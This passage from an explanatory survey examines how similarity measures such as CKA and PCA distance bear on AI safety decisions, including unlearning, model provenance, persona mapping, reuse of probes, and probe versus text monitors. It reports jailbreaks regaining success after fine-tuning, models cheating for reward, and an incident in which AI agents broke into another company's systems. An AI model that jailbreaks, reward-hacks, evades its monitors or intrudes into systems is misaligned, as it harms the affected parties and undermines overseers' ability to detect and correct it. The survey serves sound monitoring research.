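| With the penalty on more layers | 10.0% (layers 19–32) | 19.3% (layers 15–23) |

The first choice worked for the larger model and failed for the smaller one. In the smaller model, the penalty stopped the movement in layers 20 to 26 but did not change it in later layers. Zhu and colleagues then extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, all of which had ratios of at least 1.09, and this restored safety. In the larger model, extending the penalty to layers with ratios below 1 made matters worse, which supports using the ratio as a boundary. But they list only one random seed for training, so some of these differences could come from chance.

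Zhu and colleagues had to use considerable judgement in applying the ratio. They dismissed layer 6 of the smaller model as noise, though its ratio of 2.21 was almost as high as the peak, because CKA had fallen by only 0.024 on the harmful prompts. That is a reasonable guess, although in the example above a fall of 0.003 was enough to disable a monitor. They also left out layers 9 and 10 of the larger model, where CKA fell by 0.079 and 0.087 and the ratio was about 1.3. Layer 20 of the smaller model was among their first choices with a fall of 0.080.

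Chance similarity could also affect the ratio, because these layers have 2,048 or 3,584 units and each set has only 300 prompts. Suppose the effective dimension is 30 on the harmful prompts and 60 on the harmless ones. The chance level of CKA would be about 0.10 and 0.20 respectively, and equal real changes would then give a ratio of about 0.9/0.8 = 1.13. The layers that Zhu and colleagues added at the deep end of the smaller model had ratios between 1.09 and 1.22. Debiased CKA would be a better choice.

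A more basic problem is that the ratio can miss the movement the penalty is meant to prevent. CKA subtracts the average activity from each set of prompts, so if training moved all 300 harmful prompts the same distance along the safety direction, CKA on those prompts would still be 1. The ratio can find the right layers only if training changes how the harmful prompts are arranged relative to one another, for example by moving some farther than others.

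CKA was still good enough for this decision because Zhu and colleagues used it to choose which layers to try and how far to extend the penalty, but not to judge whether the penalty had worked. They tested the model's behaviour after each attempt, so they saw the failure in the smaller model immediately. A comparison with randomly chosen blocks of layers would show how much the ratio helped. The results also cover a narrow range of cases, since the original problem did not appear in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in two other model families, or with a different reasoning dataset.

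### Has the model really forgotten?

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous information. A model that no longer gives the right answers may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tried to tell these cases apart by looking inside the model. They then checked whether the knowledge came back when they briefly retrained each model.

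One measure is CKA between the original and the altered model. Another is mean PCA distance, which is how far each layer's average activity has moved along the original model's first two principal components. CKA discards this average, which is the only thing mean PCA distance compares between the models.

When Xu and colleagues trained a model to forget one set of material, its accuracy on that material fell, but CKA stayed near 1 in every layer. Retraining restored most of the accuracy. The results differed more when they made 100 unlearning requests in a row. This table shows one model, Yi-6B, after unlearning with different step sizes. Before unlearning, its accuracy on the material to be forgotten was 78.9%.

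| Step size | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

A large distance showed, before any retraining, that the unlearning had wrecked the model, so a developer could use it to stop such a run early. The accuracies in the second and third rows both suggest that the model has forgotten nearly everything, but only the third model, which had the large distance, had changed beyond repair. It had also lost the knowledge it was supposed to keep, on which its accuracy was 1.8% even after retraining.

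Showing that a model has lost only the target knowledge is much harder. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one experiment, accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on the other material fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and recovered to 58.3%. The mean PCA distance before retraining was 11.8, almost the same as in the second row of the table, where accuracy recovered completely.

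The two models differed in their retraining material as well as in the method. The model in the table was retrained on the forgotten material, while the other was retrained only on material it was supposed to keep. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance. The apparently permanent loss may therefore reflect the retraining as much as the model, and Xu and colleagues call it only "seemingly irreversible".

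CKA can't show whether knowledge has been deleted either. A small direction can vanish, along with any knowledge it holds, while CKA stays at 0.997. Stretching one direction or moving one group of inputs can lower CKA a lot without destroying anything. Principal components have an additional problem in models with massive activations, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, the other model in these experiments, because the first component has little to do with the meaning of the text.

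Xu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can certify lasting unlearning. They recommend combining behavioural tests, limited retraining and internal measures. Retraining is the most direct of these tests of whether unlearning lasts, but its result holds only for the amount and kind of retraining used.

### Tracing where a model came from

Someone who releases a model may have built it from another developer's model without permission. Comparing the weights can reveal this, but fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging models make the comparison less reliable, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains. *REEF* (2024) instead gives both models the same inputs and uses CKA to compare the activity in their layers. A high score suggests that one model derives from the other.

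CKA's insensitivity to small directions is an advantage here. Fine-tuning may add or remove many small features, and a measure that reacted strongly to each of them would fail to trace a layer to its source. CKA would still clearly match the layer with the lost direction to its source.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF again on 34 public models, using each model's activity on 200 statements. The true source ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. In two broader comparisons, a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair 95% and 97% of the time. This is good enough to draw up a shortlist but would be weak evidence for an accusation, because a cut-off that flagged 5% of unrelated models would wrongly flag 50 out of 1,000.

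With only 200 statements, chance similarity may affect the order. If the suspect model has an effective dimension of 50, a candidate with an effective dimension of 80 would have a chance score of about 0.32, and one with 20 would have about 0.16. This difference has nothing to do with either candidate's origin. Shuffling the statements would correct for it, but separately trained language models also resemble each other to some degree, so a shuffled baseline is too easy to beat. A fair baseline for this decision is the score between models known to be independent.

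Before computing CKA, the retest divided each unit's activity by its standard deviation, as REEF does. This keeps a few units with massive activations from dominating the score, but it removes CKA's invariance to rotation, which researchers usually take for granted. CKA is also symmetric, so determining which model came first requires release dates or training records.

### Mapping a model's character

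A chatbot normally plays a helpful assistant, but it can slip into other characters. *The Assistant Axis* maps these characters by recording a language model's average activity while it plays each of many roles, then finding the principal components of the results. The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, to roles close to the usual assistant, such as an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. Some components order the roles similarly in all three models tested, but others are specific to one model, such as one in Gemma that seems to separate solitary intellectual roles from sociable ones.

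A similar map of personality traits puts "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end of the first component and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. Two different lists of words gave a similar main axis, which is encouraging. The researchers named the components by looking at which roles lay at each end, so the names are partly a matter of judgement.

The order of the components depends on the list of roles. Suppose fantastical characters differ from assistant-like ones by 4 units along one direction. The variance along this direction is 4 if half the roles are fantastical and 1.44 if a tenth are. Another trait with a variance of 2 in both cases would rank below this direction in the first case and above it in the second, although the model is the same.

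A map like this can support a decision about a common kind of drift, such as how far a conversation has moved from the usual assistant. It can't show that a model has no dangerous traits, because a rare trait may lie in one of the small components, as the hard features did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, or may not appear at all if none of the roles brings it out. Using the axis for control also requires evidence that moving the activity along it changes the model's behavior, which the share of variance doesn't provide.

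### Carrying probes and test results to a new version

The developer in the first section wanted to know whether old safety tests and an old probe still applied after a little more training. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, show why old test results are unsafe to rely on. They trained three language models to refuse harmful requests, using a standard method based on pairs of better and worse answers. One kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its rules, then succeeded 2.7% of the time on average. After further training on ordinary, harmless instructions, it succeeded 43.6% of the time.

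Two models can also pass the same tests but respond differently to further training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of each of three sizes of the Qwen1.5 model. One copy went straight to safety training, and the other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Both copies then refused nearly all harmful requests. But when the researchers trained both on the same new harmful examples, the copy that had earlier learned from harmful answers generally became unsafe sooner.

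Yang and colleagues detected a difference beforehand by finding the 20 words that activity in the middle and later layers most strongly favoured while the model was refusing. In the 4-billion version, the lists from the copy with the harmful past contained on average about 0.1 more words for harmful goals or methods. The difference is small and might not cause the later behaviour, since the same past training could explain both. Still, it shows that copies with identical refusal rates can differ in a way that matters later.

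A probe trained on one network can fail on another even when the two have a perfect CKA score. Network B from the first section is a rotated copy of network A, so their CKA is 1. The probe for size in network A uses only the second unit. On network B, it gives 3 for the cat, 1.8 for the dog, −1.8 for the car and −3 for the truck. These values separate animals from vehicles, but the probe gets the size of the dog and the car wrong, so it does no better than guessing. A new probe trained on network B would get all four sizes right.

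Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so it probably rotates a layer much less than training from scratch does. But it can still shift the average activity, which affects a probe with a fixed threshold but not CKA. In layers 15 to 19 of the larger model that Zhu and colleagues studied, reasoning training moved the activity on harmful prompts by an average of 7 units along the safety direction. A probe reading that direction would have given very different values after the update.

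Zhu and colleagues trained new probes for each version. After reasoning training, the new probes still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, so this information had survived. The result doesn't show whether the old probes would still have worked.

The most direct test is to run the old probe on the new model's activity in cases where the right answer is known. Such cases are scarce for deception. Running the old probe on both versions of the model and comparing its outputs on the same inputs needs no labels, and is a better substitute than a general similarity score. In the example with forty directions, the two sets of outputs would be unrelated, even though CKA was 0.997. Matching outputs would show that the probe's reading hasn't changed on those inputs, but the signal might no longer mean the same thing in the new model.

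Guan and colleagues also reused steering vectors, which alter a model's activity while it answers, without recomputing them after the harmless training. The most effective of these methods lowered the success rate of one jailbreak by 10 percentage points before the training and by 13 afterwards. For a second jailbreak, the benefit shrank from 9 points to 4. Because the benefit grew in one case and shrank in the other, no one could have predicted both results from a single similarity score for the two versions of the model.

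### Which properties each decision needs

| | Choosing layers | Judging unlearning | Tracing origin | Mapping character | Reusing a probe | Reusing test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to ignore (invariance) | Rotation, rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Rotation, rescaling, ordinary fine-tuning | Rotation, rescaling | Only those that leave the probe's output alone | Only those that later layers undo |
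| Sensitivity to small directions | Useful | Essential | A drawback | Essential for rare traits | Essential for the probe's own direction | Essential |
| Calibrated zero | Equal drift on both sets of prompts, corrected for chance | A model that never saw the material | Independently trained models | Roles shuffled at random | A probe that guesses | Updates known to leave behaviour unchanged |
| Average or worst case | Average for each layer | Worst case over facts | Average | Average for main traits, worst case for rare ones | Worst case over kinds of misbehaviour | Worst case over tested properties |
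| Direction of comparison | Either | Predict the old activity from the new | Either, with dates to show which came first | Both, when comparing models | Old probe on new activity | Predict the old activity from the new |
| Input coverage | Harmful and harmless prompts that are otherwise alike | Forgotten, related and unrelated material | Varied text that all the models can handle | Many roles, including harmful ones | Cases the monitor will meet in use | Everything the old tests covered |
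| Causal check | Apply the penalty and test behaviour | Retrain and test recall | None; compare weights and records | Push the activity along the component | Shift the probe's direction and watch behaviour | Rerun the tests, or a sample of them |

CKA comes closest to meeting the requirements for tracing origin, but it is a poor fit for judging unlearning, where almost every requirement is different. A measure that ignores all invertible linear maps is better for judging unlearning, but Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that it needs more inputs than the layer has independent units. With 300 prompts and 2,048 units, researchers would have to reduce the number of dimensions first, and might discard the small direction they were looking for.

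Whether to use an average or a worst case depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the average is wrong about one layer in a penalty experiment, the researchers lose some computing time. If a monitor misses one kind of deception, good performance on nineteen other kinds may not help. A worst case over named properties, as suggested in the section on variance, is therefore better suited to decisions about monitoring.

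### Will geometry help control AI?

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the shapes formed by a network's activity its data structures. For example, researchers have found that language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. Goodfire compares studying computation without these shapes to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. It expects that developers who fully understood both the shapes and the computation could know when a model will fail, audit it with confidence and reshape its training.

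Its main example is a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The network's activity for different positions of the car forms a curve. When the researchers moved the activity along this curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

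The circle of months shows why a straight line can fail. The midpoint of a straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which represents no month, while a path around the edge passes through April or October. Most steering methods add a fixed direction to the activity, so they can push a model into states it does not normally enter.

Goodfire also criticises sparse autoencoders for breaking such shapes into pieces. In one language model, words with similar endings lay on a single curve, but a sparse autoencoder described the curve with 23 features. Automatic labels for these features included words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port" and boundaries between XML tags. A reader would probably not guess from the labels alone that the curve represented rhyme.

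The car experiment is more convincing than a similarity score because it includes a causal check. But it is much easier than most safety problems, since the car's position is a single number that the researchers know exactly, and nobody has a comparable measurement of honesty. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, presents much of its case as a belief about what future methods will achieve. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a safety problem. It reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to earn a reward, and probes that detect it. This result also depends on finding the right signal for one question, which a general score of similarity between two networks doesn't do.

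Others doubt that internal methods are ready for the hardest cases. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Henry also looked at the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, but could not run the main model themselves. The words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in the 91-page report by METR, one of the organisations involved. Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools for reading a model's activity, and accepts that existing ones are young.

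Guan and colleagues compared probes with monitors that read only the text, using answers from a 32-billion-parameter language model. They set each monitor's threshold to raise a false alarm on about 1% of safe answers. On new answers, one of the best probes caught 90% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the safe ones. A text monitor trained on the same data caught 93% and raised false alarms on 0.2%.

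Probes did better in other respects. They need far less computation, because they use activity the model has already computed. When the monitors had to flag harmful answers while the model was still writing, one probe caught 91% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while the best text monitor caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Probes also helped repair the damage from harmless training. In one model, blocking the answers that a probe flagged reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 50% to 4%. Guan and colleagues conclude that internal methods can complement behavioural safeguards but don't generally replace them.

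Their comparison probably favours text monitors, because the harm in a harmful answer is usually visible in the text. AISI's findings are a greater concern where misbehaviour is harder to see in the text, and a probe might have a larger advantage there. Testing this would require tasks where researchers can independently verify whether the model misbehaved, such as programming problems where they can check whether it solved the task or cheated.
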